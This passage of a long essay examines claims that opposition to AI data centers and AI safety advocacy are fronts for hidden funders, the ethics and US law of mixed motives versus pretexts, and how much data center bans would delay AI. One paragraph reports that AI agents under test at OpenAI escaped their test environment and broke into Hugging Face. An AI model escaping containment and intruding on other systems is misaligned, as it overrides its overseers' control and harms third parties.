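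Sometimes the alleged funding did not exist. Kevin O'Leary, a television personality who is investing in an enormous data center in Utah, said on Fox News that his team had found two Chinese "cells" in the state. He meant the progressive nonprofit Alliance for a Better Utah and the political consultancy Elevate Strategies. NPR checked the nonprofit's tax records for a story titled *The theory taking the rich by storm* on WNYC's site. The group had taken in about $200,000 in 2024, roughly what it had raised every year for a decade. On June 25, O'Leary said he had "no evidence" of Chinese funding for either organization or for the people he had named, most of whom went on to sue him for defamation. By then he had agreed to cut the project to a quarter of its original size.

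### Accounts that really were foreign

OpenAI has caught some foreign interference in the US debate over AI. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts that the company banned. The operators of one group wrote their prompts in Chinese, posed online as Americans, and asked ChatGPT for short comments and comic strips about how data centers raise electricity prices. OpenAI thinks they probably worked for a private Chinese company with provincial governments as clients. The comics drew on a real regional newspaper's reporting about what a grid operator pays power plants to stand by. The complaint about electricity prices is one of the better-founded objections to data centers, at least in the region that PJM serves.

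Most of the posts got little or no response, and OpenAI found no sign that they had spread beyond the operators' own accounts. Ben Nimmo, who leads its threat investigations, told reporters that the debate predated the operation and that he saw no sign the operation had succeeded in interfering. OpenAI needs data centers and would gain from discrediting the people who oppose them, so its conclusion that the operation failed deserves some credence.

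The social network X reported similar proportions in August. About 200 of the 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts it had identified, or one in a thousand, had posted about AI and energy, according to Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026). The headline doesn't convey how small that share is.

Industry groups have collected other foreign posts, but they admit that they can't say how many come from China or its proxies. Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* lists several of their examples. One is "Indiana Life", a Facebook page with 44,000 followers that is run from Bangladesh and posts repeatedly about how data centers will damage the state. But 404 Media, which has investigated pages of this kind, describes a familiar spam business in which people fill Facebook with AI-generated images and profit from ads and links. The spammers have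 noticed that Americans hate data centers, so they post about them to make money.

Darren Linvill, who tracks foreign influence campaigns at Clemson University, told NPR, "We haven't found much." He couldn't rule out secret payments to influencers but saw no need for them, because the complaints came from real people who meant them. The theory that opposition is a front may therefore be unhelpful even to people who want the data centers built. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a right-leaning think tank, warned that "pretending AI anxiety is fake" was the surest way to fail.

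### Accusing the people who fear catastrophe

Safety advocates faced the same kind of accusation in the autumn, when they were talking almost entirely about catastrophe. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A week after the companies disclosed this, 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter asking the government to slow the automation of AI research. On September 8, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, accusing it of "gambling with our lives" in a series of posts that drew more than 170 million views.

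*How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026), an article in the conservative student newspaper The Stanford Review, called all this part of a "premeditated effort" by effective altruists to build support for a government-mandated slowdown. Wang's evidence is mostly jobs, donations and friendships. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organize the employees' letter. Page Hedley, one of Guidelight's leaders, has had an account on the Effective Altruism Forum since 2015 and was a director at Longview Philanthropy, which once received $17.9 million from Sam Bankman-Fried's charitable fund. Another leader, Steven Adler, donated to a political committee funded mainly by Anthropic through an intermediary. Two congressmen who introduced AI bills two days after the Hugging Face disclosure had accepted donations that campaign finance records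 list under Anthropic's name.

Wang is right that many of these people know one another, share a philosophy and draw on the same few donors, but some of the links are weak. Bankman-Fried's fund collapsed in 2022, before Hedley joined Longview in 2024. Wang also counts Adler's time at the Roots of Progress Institute, but the institute exists to promote technological progress, so the link is poor evidence of a plot to slow it. The same method would link Wang's article in The Stanford Review to the investor Peter Thiel, who co-founded the publication as a student, and that link would also prove little about who wanted the article written.

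Donors such as Coefficient Giving do fund AI safety groups because they fear AI, so the claim about purpose is true here, though it failed for the European climate donors. But they state this purpose publicly rather than hiding it. To support the claim about effect, Wang would have to show that the network produced the alarm. The break-in at Hugging Face alarmed people without any help from a nonprofit, and Hedley had been worrying for years. According to a New Yorker report that Alexander quotes, Hedley was an adviser at OpenAI in 2017 and was already proposing that AI companies form a coalition to avoid a catastrophic race.

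Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, concluded that the charge of running a coordinated influence campaign "fits the accusers just as much". Using AI tools and keyword searches, he collected more than 10,000 tweets from the weeks around Coxon's resignation and sorted them into nine lines of attack, including calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", tying AI safety to the "woke left", and arguing that existing liability law makes new regulation unnecessary. All nine became much more common immediately after Coxon resigned. Many of the busiest accounts belonged to the White House, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, political groups that the industry supports, and people associated with the podcast All-In.

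Johnston also takes a side in this dispute. He founded the Midas Project, a watchdog group that presses AI companies to keep their safety promises, and he published the analysis in the newsletter Model Republic. He selected accounts that were promoting the attacks, so his figures can't show what share of all the criticism came from the industry. One would also expect a sudden jump if sincere critics had all just read the same viral posts. He acknowledges that some prolific critics had no known industry ties, and that well-funded safety groups deserve skepticism as well. But he does establish that people with a large financial or political interest in avoiding regulation helped spread the claim that their opponents were a front.

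Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, objects more specifically to organizations that survey the public to find whichever messages will turn people against AI. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, a letter to his newsletter's readers, he says he respects the honesty of someone who sincerely fears extinction, even though he deeply disagrees. He cites a British group's study in which extinction did poorly as a message, while AI in warfare and harm to the environment did better. He tells readers to expect a flood of arguments on those themes.

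Ng thinks the result could resemble what happened to nuclear power. In his account, oil companies spent years spreading fear of it, and the world burned more fossil fuel instead, causing millions of early deaths. He now considers whether people who argue against AI hold a consistent position or are "just promoting whatever concerns they think will sway the public".

Campaigns of every kind, including those on Ng's side, test their messages. *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash* (Capelouto, 2026) cites a report that a group backed by technology figures paid influencers to make videos portraying China as a technological threat. Campaigners use testing to decide which of their beliefs to mention first, which is not dishonest if they hold all of them. Still, Ng's suspicion is the hardest of these to dismiss, because some safety advocates have proposed what he describes. The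 people on LessWrong who wanted to fund artists' lawsuits in 2022 were looking for a complaint that would work. But an advocate who states both worries openly would meet Ng's own standard.

### The opposite accusation

Ng also accuses large AI companies of exaggerating the danger so that governments will restrict the free models that compete with theirs. Left-wing critics of the industry often agree, though they share few of his other opinions.

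In *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*, Legum (2026) describes the theory as it stood in September, after Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay calling for companies to slow down. Legum found Amodei's proposals "relatively toothless" and saw no real indication that Anthropic was holding back its own models. Chinese companies were releasing models with many of the same abilities at a fraction of the price. Roger McNamee, a venture capitalist, argued on television that Anthropic and OpenAI were in a "panic mode" before their planned stock offerings, and that they wanted the government to ban open-source competitors in the name of safety. Elon Musk first called Coxon's resignation part of a "psy op", but within days he agreed that AI had roughly a one-in-ten chance of causing human extinction and endorsed Amodei's call to slow down.

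Alexander answers several versions of this theory. Some people say that companies talk about danger to make their products sound powerful. Others say the companies want to distract the public from plagiarism and water use, and most say they want rules that only a few large companies can satisfy. Besides the 2024 survey of AI researchers, Alexander cites people who made sacrifices when they left technology companies. Hinton gave up his job at Google to warn people. Daniel Kokotajlo risked losing $2 million in stock by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticize OpenAI when he left. Alexander also links to a 62-page record of a conversation from October 2013, when Anthropic didn't exist and Amodei wasn't working in the technology industry. In it, Amodei debated the risks of superintelligence with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others.

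The record from 2013 makes it very hard to believe that Amodei invented his fear to sell a product or protect a stock offering. Altman's conduct doesn't fit that explanation well either, since he said on September 11 that OpenAI would delay its offering because of safety concerns. But McNamee's suspicion is partly about what the companies want the government to do, and a person can sincerely fear AI while favoring rules that happen to hurt a rival. Amodei's opinions in 2013 are little help in judging whether a proposed rule is self-serving, which requires reading the rule to see whom it would bind.

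### What real borrowing would add

Coxon and the employees who signed the letter raised their own concern, that AI might kill people, and critics still accused them of a plot. O'Leary accused the groups he named in Utah of working for China, and those groups had no evident connection to AI safety. Staying out of disputes over data centers and copyright is therefore unlikely to protect safety advocates from charges of bad faith.

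Local opponents do have something to lose from hidden funding. O'Leary had to back down because there was no hidden money to find. Suppose a safety group had been secretly paying Alliance for a Better Utah in order to slow AI. The tax records might have shown a jump in income, NPR would have reported a very different story, and O'Leary could have said he was right about the hidden money and wrong only about its source. The alliance was also backing a lawsuit by five local residents who said nobody had properly consulted them about the project. Their complaint would have been just as strong, but they would have had to spend their time answering questions about someone else's motives.

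The accusers would also have better evidence of purpose than the American Energy Institute produced. The 2023 proposal for a legal charity is still public, including its aim of scaring off investors, so a group that followed such a plan without telling its partners would be relying on critics not to find the proposal.

Disclosing funding and motives in advance removes most of that danger. If a safety group announces both its grant to a neighborhood association and its fear that AI could cause human extinction, critics can still attack it, but they have nothing hidden to expose. The group might still lose its tax exemption if officials like Smith succeeded, and some people would repeat the accusation without reading the announcement. The European foundations made most of their climate grants openly, yet within weeks a newspaper had linked them to China.

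## When a mixed motive becomes a pretext, in ethics and in law

People who accuse others of bad faith rarely define it. Most speakers at a public hearing leave out some of their reasons. A neighbor who complains about a data center's noise may also worry about the value of her house, and few people would call her complaint dishonest. Philosophers have tried to work out when an unstated reason makes an argument dishonest, and American judges have had to decide when it should defeat a lawsuit or invalidate a law. Judges have tolerated unstated reasons far more from private people than from governments.

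### Arguing from other people's premises

Someone who fears that AI could cause human extinction and talks to a town about its water is appealing to a worry they may not share. The American philosopher John Rawls, who asked how citizens with incompatible beliefs could justify laws to one another, thought people could do this honestly. In *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited* (1997), he called the method "reasoning from conjecture". The speaker guesses what the other person believes and tries to show that those beliefs support some conclusion, without claiming to share them.

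In *Further Thoughts on Talking to the Unreasonable*, Stevens and Clayton discuss a speech Bernie Sanders gave in 2015 at Liberty University, an evangelical Christian institution, years before he proposed a data center moratorium. Sanders described himself as a secular Jew, then quoted the New Testament to argue that Christians should see income inequality as one of the great moral issues of the time.

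Rawls held that conjecture, or arguing from premises the speaker doesn't hold, must be "sincere and not manipulative". Speakers have to explain their intentions and admit that they don't share the premises. A safety advocate could tell a town, "I came because AI frightens me, but your own concern for your river is a reason to examine the permit closely." Residents can then decide how much to trust the advocate's advice about the river.

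Rawls also thought that people may use political power only if they sincerely believe that the reasons they would give for doing so are sufficient. Suppose a legislator votes to ban a data center because they fear AI could cause human extinction, but publicly cites the center's water use, which they consider real but trivial. The legislator would fail Rawls's test even if every figure they cited were correct, because they don't believe the water use justifies a ban.

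Rawls meant these duties for judges, officials and candidates who are settling fundamental questions, not for newspapers, churches or campaign groups. He considered the duties moral, not legal. But he asked ordinary citizens to think about laws as if they were legislators, so his standard is a reasonable guide for a conscientious campaigner.

Rawls wanted laws to rest on reasons that everyone could accept, but he let people bring any belief into a political debate as long as they offered such reasons in due course. On matters of fact, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason*, this meant widely accepted truths and the uncontroversial conclusions of science. Scientists disagree about extinction from AI, so a safety advocate who fears it has grounds for also talking about electricity bills, but not for hiding the fear, even if leaving it out might seem more civil.

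Tyndal (2019), in *Public Reason, Non-Public Reasons, and the Accessibility Requirement*, is more permissive. He argues that citizens don't disrespect one another by arguing from reasons that others may not share, because proposing a law is different from demanding that people obey it. But he objects to knowingly exploiting someone's bad reasoning. In his example, Ari notices that Sky's badly founded beliefs could lead her, through faulty reasoning, to support his policy, and he presses the argument even though he knows it is bad. If someone already believes that each chatbot prompt uses a bottle of water, a campaigner who knows this is wrong and builds on it instead of correcting it is exploiting a mistake in the same way, even without having invented the claim.

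Newey, in *Political deception*, thinks it too demanding to condemn every speaker who uses a claim they reject to lead a listener to a true belief, a practice Augustine called "counter-deception". For Newey, deception is illicit only if its final aim is to produce a false belief. A safety advocate who uses the water claim to convince people that a data center is dangerous might therefore not be guilty of illicit deception, if the advocate believes the danger is real.

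Newey leaves open whether any particular deception is justified, and the defense fits the water example badly. The listener comes to believe that the data center endangers the river, which the speaker doesn't believe. If the company switches to air cooling, only the listener will be satisfied.

### Leaving a reason out

A speaker can also mislead people without stating or exploiting anything false. In *Judicial Sincerity*, Schwartzman (2008) asks what judges owe the public when they explain their decisions, and distinguishes sincerity from candor. People are sincere if they believe what they say. Candor also requires disclosure, though writers disagree about how much. A narrow definition requires judges to disclose enough to avoid knowingly misleading anyone about a decision, while a broader one requires them to disclose everything they think relevant to it.

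Schwartzman imagines a judge who believes that either of two legal reasons would justify a ruling. The judge prefers one of them, but two colleagues accept only the other. To keep the court unanimous, the judge writes an opinion based only on the reason they all accept. The opinion is sincere and doesn't mislead anyone about the basis of the court's decision. It is candid in the narrow sense but not in the broader one, because it leaves out the reason the judge prefers.

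A story about Saint Athanasius shows how someone can fail even the narrow standard without telling a lie. He was rowing on a river when his persecutors, rowing the other way, asked him where the traitor Athanasius was. "Not far away," he replied, and rowed past them.

Newey judges such cases by what a reasonable observer would think the speaker was inviting the listener to believe. He applies this test to an answer Britain's Ministry of Defence drafted in 2003, in case journalists asked whether the prime minister's office was involved in an announcement about the source of a BBC story. The answer was that the ministry had made the decision to issue a statement. Journalists would naturally have concluded that the prime minister's office wasn't involved, which was untrue. Leahy and Gabe judged silence among safety advocates in much the same way.

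The question of whether motives matter is harder when a speaker's reasons are true and sufficient. *Motive Matters*, a paper in political theory, considers a racist who argues against affirmative action. Reasonable people disagree about that policy, and he may use the best arguments against it, but he would not oppose it without his prejudice. The paper distinguishes people who disagree "for good reasons" from those who merely disagree "with good reasons".

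Schwartzman's *The Sincerity of Public Reason* (2010) defends a duty to be sincere in political argument but rejects a stricter requirement about motives. His position seems better for disputes over AI, because what someone thinks is justified can differ from what gets them to act. A lawyer may take a wrongful-death case mainly to become famous and still sincerely think the family should win. Similarly, a safety advocate might have heard of Southaven only because AI frightens them, and still think the company should shut down any turbines it runs without permits. Their position differs from that of a racist who would have no objection to a policy without his prejudice.

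### One rule, several reasons

Allies don't have to share their reasons. In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, Sunstein (1994) described "incompletely theorized agreements", in which people agree on a result and a modest explanation for it without agreeing on any deeper principle. Some people want to protect endangered species for nature's sake, some because ecosystems depend on them, and others because an obscure species might yield a medicine. Similarly, some people favor strict liability, the rule that someone must pay for certain harms even if they weren't careless, because they find it efficient, while others think it spreads losses fairly or protects basic rights.

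Sunstein, a legal scholar, thinks courts depend on such agreements because judges have many cases to decide and will never settle their philosophical differences. He also considers them a form of respect, because they let people who have to live together resolve a dispute without attacking each other's deepest commitments. Philosophers disagree about whether such agreement is enough to make a law legitimate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "consensus" theorists want a law to rest on reasons that everyone could accept as relevant, while "convergence" theorists are satisfied if each person has a sufficient reason of their own, even one that no one else considers relevant.

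In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) applied Sunstein's idea to AI. They thought that people concerned about present harms and people concerned about much more powerful future systems were wasting influence by appearing divided. Both groups could support limits on military AI, for example, or more caution about publishing research that others could misuse. Some would want that caution because it protects vulnerable people from abuse, and others because they fear the open development of very advanced systems.

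Stix and Maas recommend such agreements when a practical problem is urgent and the underlying dispute won't end soon. They also expect the agreements to be brittle, because partners who have never discussed their differences won't know which future question will divide them. Agreeing too early might also cut short a conversation that would have led both sides to prefer another policy.

In their view, the worst outcome is an agreement that everyone shares only because it is vague. They contrast a certification scheme that specifies safety tests, so that a company knows what to do, with a statement that developers should "ensure responsible AI development". The national moratorium's undefined standard of "safe and effective" is closer to the vague statement, while a demand that a company get permits for its turbines is more like the certification scheme.

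How misleading it is to leave out a motive depends partly on what the audience assumes. Supporters of a law on endangered species don't deceive anyone by leaving out their philosophy, because everybody knows that people support such laws for different reasons. Listeners at a county hearing may not expect a speaker to have other reasons. If a man complains there about electricity bills, they will probably assume that they are his real concern.

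### Four questions for an advocate

These arguments suggest four questions for telling a mixed motive from a pretext:

- Does the speaker believe the claim?
- Would the speaker still think the measure justified if it did nothing for their other aim?
- Has the speaker disclosed that aim to the people they are trying to persuade?
- Do the speaker's partners know about it?

Knowingly making a false claim is dishonest whatever the answers to the other questions. A true claim is a pretext if the speaker doesn't think it justifies the measure and hides the reason they think does. Someone who has only that other reason can still be honest by saying so, as Rawls required. Partners need a separate question because they have more to lose than an audience does. They may share evidence with the speaker, turn down other help, or let the speaker negotiate for them.

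Four invented advocates all fear extinction from AI. Ruth, the kind of advocate Masley warned about, posts that every chatbot prompt uses a bottle of water. She knows the claim is false, but it spreads well. She fails the question about belief, and telling her friends what she is doing doesn't help, because her readers still get a false number.

Colin tells a county commission that a proposed data center would raise household electricity bills. He has checked, and it is true. Privately, he thinks a fair tariff would solve the problem, and he would welcome the building if it were a car factory. He introduces himself only as a worried customer. Nothing he says is false, but his complaint is a pretext. The commission could discover this by offering him the tariff, because he would still oppose the data center and need a new objection.

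Joan campaigns against gas turbines that a company is running without permits to power a data center. She thinks the company should shut them down whatever they power, and she rarely mentions AI. She resembles Schwartzman's judge, and she doesn't have to tell everyone she meets about her fears of AI. But she should disclose them if a reporter asks why she got involved, or if the neighbors choose her to negotiate with the company. The neighbors would be relying on her to want what they want, so they need to know that she would also be glad to see the data center close.

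Hal funds a lawsuit by a group of authors against an AI company that copied pirated books. He thinks the authors deserve compensation and hopes the cost will slow the company down, and he announces both reasons with the grant. The authors know his aims before they accept, and their contract gives them every decision about settlement. Hal's support isn't a pretext, even though he would never have chosen this cause if AI didn't worry him.

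The proposed clause about untested models falls between Colin and Hal, since many voters wouldn't know its purpose.

Stevens and Clayton distinguish being disingenuous from seeming so, and Hal may still seem insincere. Listeners may suspect that an outsider with an agenda is biased, doubt that he knows enough to tell them what their own values require, or find it arrogant of him to try. Admitting that he doesn't share their belief doesn't always help, because it can make his interest in it look less genuine. Stevens and Clayton conclude that members of a community are usually better at persuading it, so Hal would do well to let the authors speak for themselves.

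### Lawsuits with a second purpose

A judge would probably let Colin's lawsuit proceed as readily as Hal's, because American courts mostly consider whether a plaintiff has a valid claim rather than why the plaintiff sued.

One reason is the Supreme Court's 1963 decision in *NAACP v. Button*. NAACP lawyers in Virginia had held meetings to explain how to challenge school segregation and invite parents to sign forms authorizing the lawyers to sue. In 1956 Virginia broadened its ban on soliciting legal business to cover organizations that supplied lawyers for cases in which they had no financial stake. The Court held that the First Amendment protected the NAACP's work. Justice William Brennan wrote that litigation was "a form of political expression" for the NAACP and a means to equal treatment, not just a way to resolve private disputes.

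The decision helps groups that want more from a lawsuit than their clients do, but the NAACP never hid its purpose. In his dissent, Justice John Marshall Harlan warned that a group and its client may want different things, a problem that an ally in a data center case now faces. The NAACP might want a frontal attack on segregation every time, while a parent who feared that the state would close the schools might prefer to give the local board longer to act. The majority replied that Virginia hadn't shown any such conflict in practice.

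The Court has protected much less admirable campaigns. In the 1950s, railroads paid for publicity against the trucking industry and made much of it appear to come from independent citizens and civic groups. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr* (1961), the Court disapproved of the deception but held that it didn't violate antitrust law, because the railroads were trying to influence legislation. Such campaigns, now called astroturfing, can be lawful even when they hide who is behind them.

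*Professional Real Estate Investors v. Columbia Pictures* (1993) limited when courts may consider a plaintiff's motive for suing. Columbia and seven other studios sued a resort hotel for copyright infringement because it rented movies on videodisc for guests to watch in their rooms. The hotel's owners countersued, saying that the case was a sham meant to suppress competition. The studios lost their copyright claim, but the Supreme Court held that their motives were irrelevant because the claim had been arguable. Under the Court's rule, judges may examine a plaintiff's motive only if the lawsuit is "objectively baseless", meaning that no reasonable litigant could realistically expect to win.

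Even after finding a suit baseless, a judge must ask whether the plaintiff was using the legal process itself to harm the defendant rather than trying to win. That question would be awkward for some safety advocates, because the 2023 proposal for a legal charity counted partly on frightening investors, which doesn't depend on winning. Under the Court's rule, however, a judge reaches that question only if the suit is baseless, so a plaintiff with a sound claim is protected.

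The rule comes from antitrust law, but other rules also restrict plaintiffs with bad motives. Federal procedure forbids filing papers for an improper purpose, such as harassment or needless delay, but judges have been reluctant to punish people for bringing claims with some merit. In *Sussman v. Bank of Israel* (1995), a federal appeals court overturned sanctions over a lawsuit partly meant to generate embarrassing publicity. It reasoned that a party seeking justified relief shouldn't suffer merely because one of its several purposes may have been improper. Many states also let people sue for abuse of process, but an ulterior motive is generally not enough if the original plaintiff used the procedure for its intended purpose.

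### Who paid for Hulk Hogan's lawsuit

The people who first proposed paying for artists' lawsuits cited Peter Thiel as their example. His case shows how little the law may require of a hidden funder. In 2007 a Gawker Media blog published a post saying he was gay. Five years later Gawker published an excerpt from a video of Terry Bollea, the wrestler known as Hulk Hogan, having sex with a friend's wife. Bollea sued for invasion of privacy, and Thiel secretly paid for the lawsuit.

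The claim had merit, but Gawker had a serious defense. In 2014 a Florida appeals court relied on the First Amendment to throw out an order to take the material down. In March 2016 a jury awarded Bollea $140 million. Reporters identified Thiel as the funder two months later, and he told The New York Times that he had spent about $10 million on cases against the company. He described the funding as deterrence more than revenge, and as one of the most philanthropic things he had done. Gawker filed for bankruptcy in June and its main site closed in August. Bollea settled for $31 million in November, so no appeals court reviewed the verdict.

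Bollea's lawyers dropped a claim that Gawker's insurance might have covered. A plaintiff who mainly wanted money would usually want an insurer involved, while a funder who wanted to ruin the company would not. Bollea could have had his own reasons for dropping the claim, but only someone who knew Thiel was funding the case could have asked whether the decision served Bollea's interest or Thiel's.

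Thiel may well have believed that Gawker had wronged Bollea and that Bollea deserved to win. If so, his money didn't make the lawsuit a pretext. But he failed to tell the jury, the defendant or the public that he was funding it. After his role became public, much of the debate turned from Bollea's privacy to whether billionaires should be able to destroy publications they dislike.

Someone who tried the same thing in an AI copyright case might also break a court rule. Since 2017, the federal court for the Northern District of California, where the authors sued Anthropic, has required the parties in a proposed class action to disclose anyone funding the claims. The federal court in New Jersey requires a wider range of litigants to identify outside funders and to state whether a funder has to approve a settlement. These rules don't forbid mixed motives, but they let judges and opponents know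 whose motives may be involved.

### Laws with a second purpose

Governments have less freedom to hide their reasons. Nuclear power is the closest comparison to a data center moratorium. Under federal law, only federal regulators can regulate the radiation safety of nuclear plants, but states can decide whether they need a plant and whether it makes economic sense. A state that fears an accident therefore has an incentive to give economic reasons for blocking a plant.

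In 1976 California banned new nuclear plants until a state commission found that the federal government had approved a proven way to dispose of high-level waste. Utilities argued that the state was really regulating safety. In *Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983), the Supreme Court agreed that a moratorium based on safety would be invalid. But it accepted California's explanation that unsolved waste problems could make the plants unreliable and expensive. The justices didn't want to search for a "true motive", since legislators vote for the same bill for different reasons. The moratorium was still in force forty years later.

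Vermont had less success. A 2006 law barred the Vermont Yankee nuclear plant from running past March 2012 without the legislature's approval, and in 2010 the state senate voted against allowing it. The plant's owner, Entergy, sued. Vermont cited economics and its plans for other kinds of energy, but recordings of the legislature's committee hearings showed that legislators who had heard they couldn't regulate safety kept returning to it and discussed finding another word for it. In *Entergy v. Shumlin* (2013), a federal appeals court struck down that law and a related one because their real purpose was radiation safety. Two weeks later, Entergy announced that it would close the plant because it was losing money.

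Both states offered economic reasons. California's were plausible and the Court looked no further, but the detailed record left by Vermont's legislators contradicted Vermont's. In *Virginia Uranium v. Warren* (2019), the Supreme Court limited this kind of inquiry. A company that wanted to mine uranium argued that Virginia had banned mining because it feared radiation from the later processing, which federal law covers. The Court upheld the ban 6–3 without a majority opinion. Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for three justices, thought that judges shouldn't hunt for hidden legislative motives when a state regulates an activity that federal law leaves to it, such as mining. Three others agreed about mining but declined to join what he wrote about motive.

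Agency officials have to explain their decisions more fully than legislators do. In 2018 the commerce secretary, Wilbur Ross, decided to ask about citizenship on the 2020 census, saying that the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce the Voting Rights Act. Documents showed that Ross had wanted the question since early in his tenure and that his staff had looked for a department that would request it. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court held that asking the question could be lawful and reasonable, but rejected the decision because its only stated reason seemed "contrived". The administration then dropped the question.

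Chief Justice John Roberts added that judges can't set aside a policy merely because officials also had unstated reasons for it. Ross could have had political reasons as well as wanting to enforce the Voting Rights Act, but he couldn't cite enforcement as his reason if it wasn't one. Roberts's distinction is close to the one between a mixed motive and a pretext.

A plaintiff wins because a judge agrees that the law was broken, and the plaintiff's motive doesn't affect that judgment. Schwartzman thinks that people who use government power owe the public their real reasons, because a government can force people to obey. If officials keep a justification to themselves, nobody can challenge it.

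The legal danger to a state that wants to pause data centers depends mainly on whether it has a reason to hide its purpose. Vermont disguised its concern about safety because federal law barred states from regulating it. A governor who genuinely fears both blackouts and extinction could probably defend a pause on construction by citing blackouts alone. If Congress ever reserved the safety of frontier AI to federal regulators, that governor would be in Vermont's position. Emails about finding a more acceptable reason than extinction could then help a company defeat the law. So could a clause about untested models in an otherwise ordinary data center ban, because it would suggest that the whole ban was about the models.

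### The noise of student parties

Even a lawsuit that meets every test of honesty can damage the law it relies on. The California Environmental Quality Act of 1970 requires public agencies to study a project's environmental effects before approving it. Anyone who thinks the study is inadequate can usually sue, whether or not they are an environmentalist. In 2011 the state's supreme court let a group of plastic bag makers use the law to challenge a city's ban on plastic bags, although the group lost.

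In Berkeley, the University of California planned to house about 1,100 students and more than 100 formerly homeless people on People's Park, a landmark of 1960s protests. Neighborhood groups sued. They openly wanted to save the park and slow the university's growth, and some neighbors were also tired of loud students. In February 2023 an appeals court ruled that the university should have studied noise from student parties and considered other sites.

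The legislature responded within seven months with a law stating that noise from a housing project's residents does not count as a significant environmental effect. The law also freed public universities from having to study alternative sites for some housing. In June 2024 the California Supreme Court applied the new law and ruled for the university.

The Legislature went much further in 2025 and exempted most new housing on urban sites from environmental review. Governor Gavin Newsom had made the state budget depend on a companion bill, which exempted other projects, including advanced manufacturing on industrial land. Legislators had many reasons besides Berkeley, above all a decades-long housing shortage, but the idea of students as pollution had given critics of the environmental review law one of their best examples.

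The case first hurt students and homeless people, who had to wait for apartments while it went on. After the reforms, the burden fell on people who had nothing to do with Berkeley. Environmental justice groups objected to the manufacturing exemption because people near industrial land, many of them poor, would lose a way to find out about pollution before a factory opened. The neighborhood groups lost their case, but they hadn't relied on the law to protect them from factories.

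The Southaven residents' case depends on a law of this kind, the requirement for air permits. President Trump already ordered federal agencies in July 2025 to speed up permits for large data centers and look for ways to exempt them from detailed environmental reviews. He didn't do this because of safety advocates, but legislators who came to see air permits mainly as a tool for stopping AI would have another argument for exemptions. If those exemptions were granted, the residents would lose the rule that protects them, while safety advocates could go back to campaigning about AI.

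## Whether these disputes reach dangerous capabilities

Safety advocates would have a better excuse for risking laws that residents rely on if the disputes did a lot to prevent a catastrophe. Critics say the disputes do very little, because permit decisions and copyright claims rarely depend on what a model can do.

A measure targets dangerous capabilities if its legal result would change when a dangerous model was swapped for a harmless one. New York's pause covers a data center that draws 50 megawatts, whether its chips are training a model that could help design a pathogen or one that recommends films. Copyright claims depend on how a company got and used someone's work, and injury claims on what happened to the user. A role-playing chatbot can do terrible harm without any of the abilities that safety advocates fear.

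| Measure | What triggers it | Who pays first | What it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data center limits | Electricity demand, or any new data center in the area | Developers of new sites | Existing sites and construction elsewhere |
| Copyright claims | Copying protected work without permission | The company that copied it | Finished models and lawfully acquired data |
| Chatbot liability | Injury to a user | The chatbot's maker or its insurer | Models that the public can't use |
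| Direct rules for frontier AI | A model's tested abilities, or the computing power that trained it | Developers of the most capable models | Dangers that tests miss, and developers abroad |

Only the direct rules target dangerous capabilities, and those based on computing power do so imprecisely, because computing power is an imperfect guide to what a model can do. But an untargeted measure can still slow dangerous work if it slows all AI development, so the size of the delay matters.

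### How long a ban would delay AI

Masley cites Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who thinks society will take decades to absorb AI. Narayanan estimated that a one-year ban on building data centers in a single state would cause a delay of about 5 to 10 hours. That assumes companies build none of the blocked data centers elsewhere, an assumption Masley considers unrealistic.

Masley doesn't explain how Narayanan got such a small answer, but simple arithmetic shows what assumptions would produce one. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks data center construction, expects 38 gigawatts of new capacity in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*. An average state would have a fiftieth of that, or 760 megawatts, which the industry would add in about a week at that pace. Without that state, the industry would therefore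 reach any given total about a week late.

Two further assumptions shorten the delay from a week to hours. The first is that nearly all the blocked sites would have served users, so frontier developers lose only 0.2 percent of their new computing power while the industry as a whole loses 2 percent. The second is that computing power accounts for half of AI progress, and better algorithms and data for the rest. The delay is then 0.1 percent of a year, or about 9 hours. Both assumptions are guesses, and Narayanan may have reasoned differently.

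The same method applies to larger bans. When Texas paused data center approvals in August, BloombergNEF analysts thought it put 20 percent of the national pipeline at risk of delay (Walton 2026, *Texas data center pause puts 20% of US pipeline at risk*). After the midterms, MacCarthy and Klaus (2026, *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers*) cited an estimate that 41 percent of planned capacity was in states backing a pause. The table below treats both figures as shares of one year's construction and keeps the assumption that computing power accounts for half of progress.

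| One-year ban | Delay if it mostly misses frontier sites | Delay if it hits them equally |
|---|---|---|
| One average state | 9 hours | 4 days |
| The same, with half the capacity built elsewhere | 4 hours | 2 days |
| States with 20 percent of construction | 4 days | 5 weeks |
| States with 41 percent of construction | 1 week | 11 weeks |
| The whole country | Does not apply | 6 months |

Unlike state or local limits, a national ban would cover every frontier site, and developers couldn't avoid it by moving to another state. Even so, six months is probably too high an estimate of the delay, because companies could finish buildings already under construction, put newer chips in old ones, move work abroad or take computing power away from users. Sanders's critic on LessWrong also guessed at a delay of months.

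Some opponents of the national bill object to it because they think it would be highly effective at slowing AI. Koopman and Frazier (2026) wrote in *Myopathy of Bernie & AOC's pausing data centers* that "pausing data centers is pausing AI." They denied that a pause would buy time for safety, and thought it would let politicians ration progress.

The delay might also come too late. Getting from a land purchase to a working data center can take more than four years, according to the SemiAnalysis report *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026), so a ban on new applications has most of its effect years later. This weakens Barnett's case for accepting badly designed rules when time is short, because someone who expects very powerful AI in 2028 gains little by blocking a data center that would have opened in 2030.

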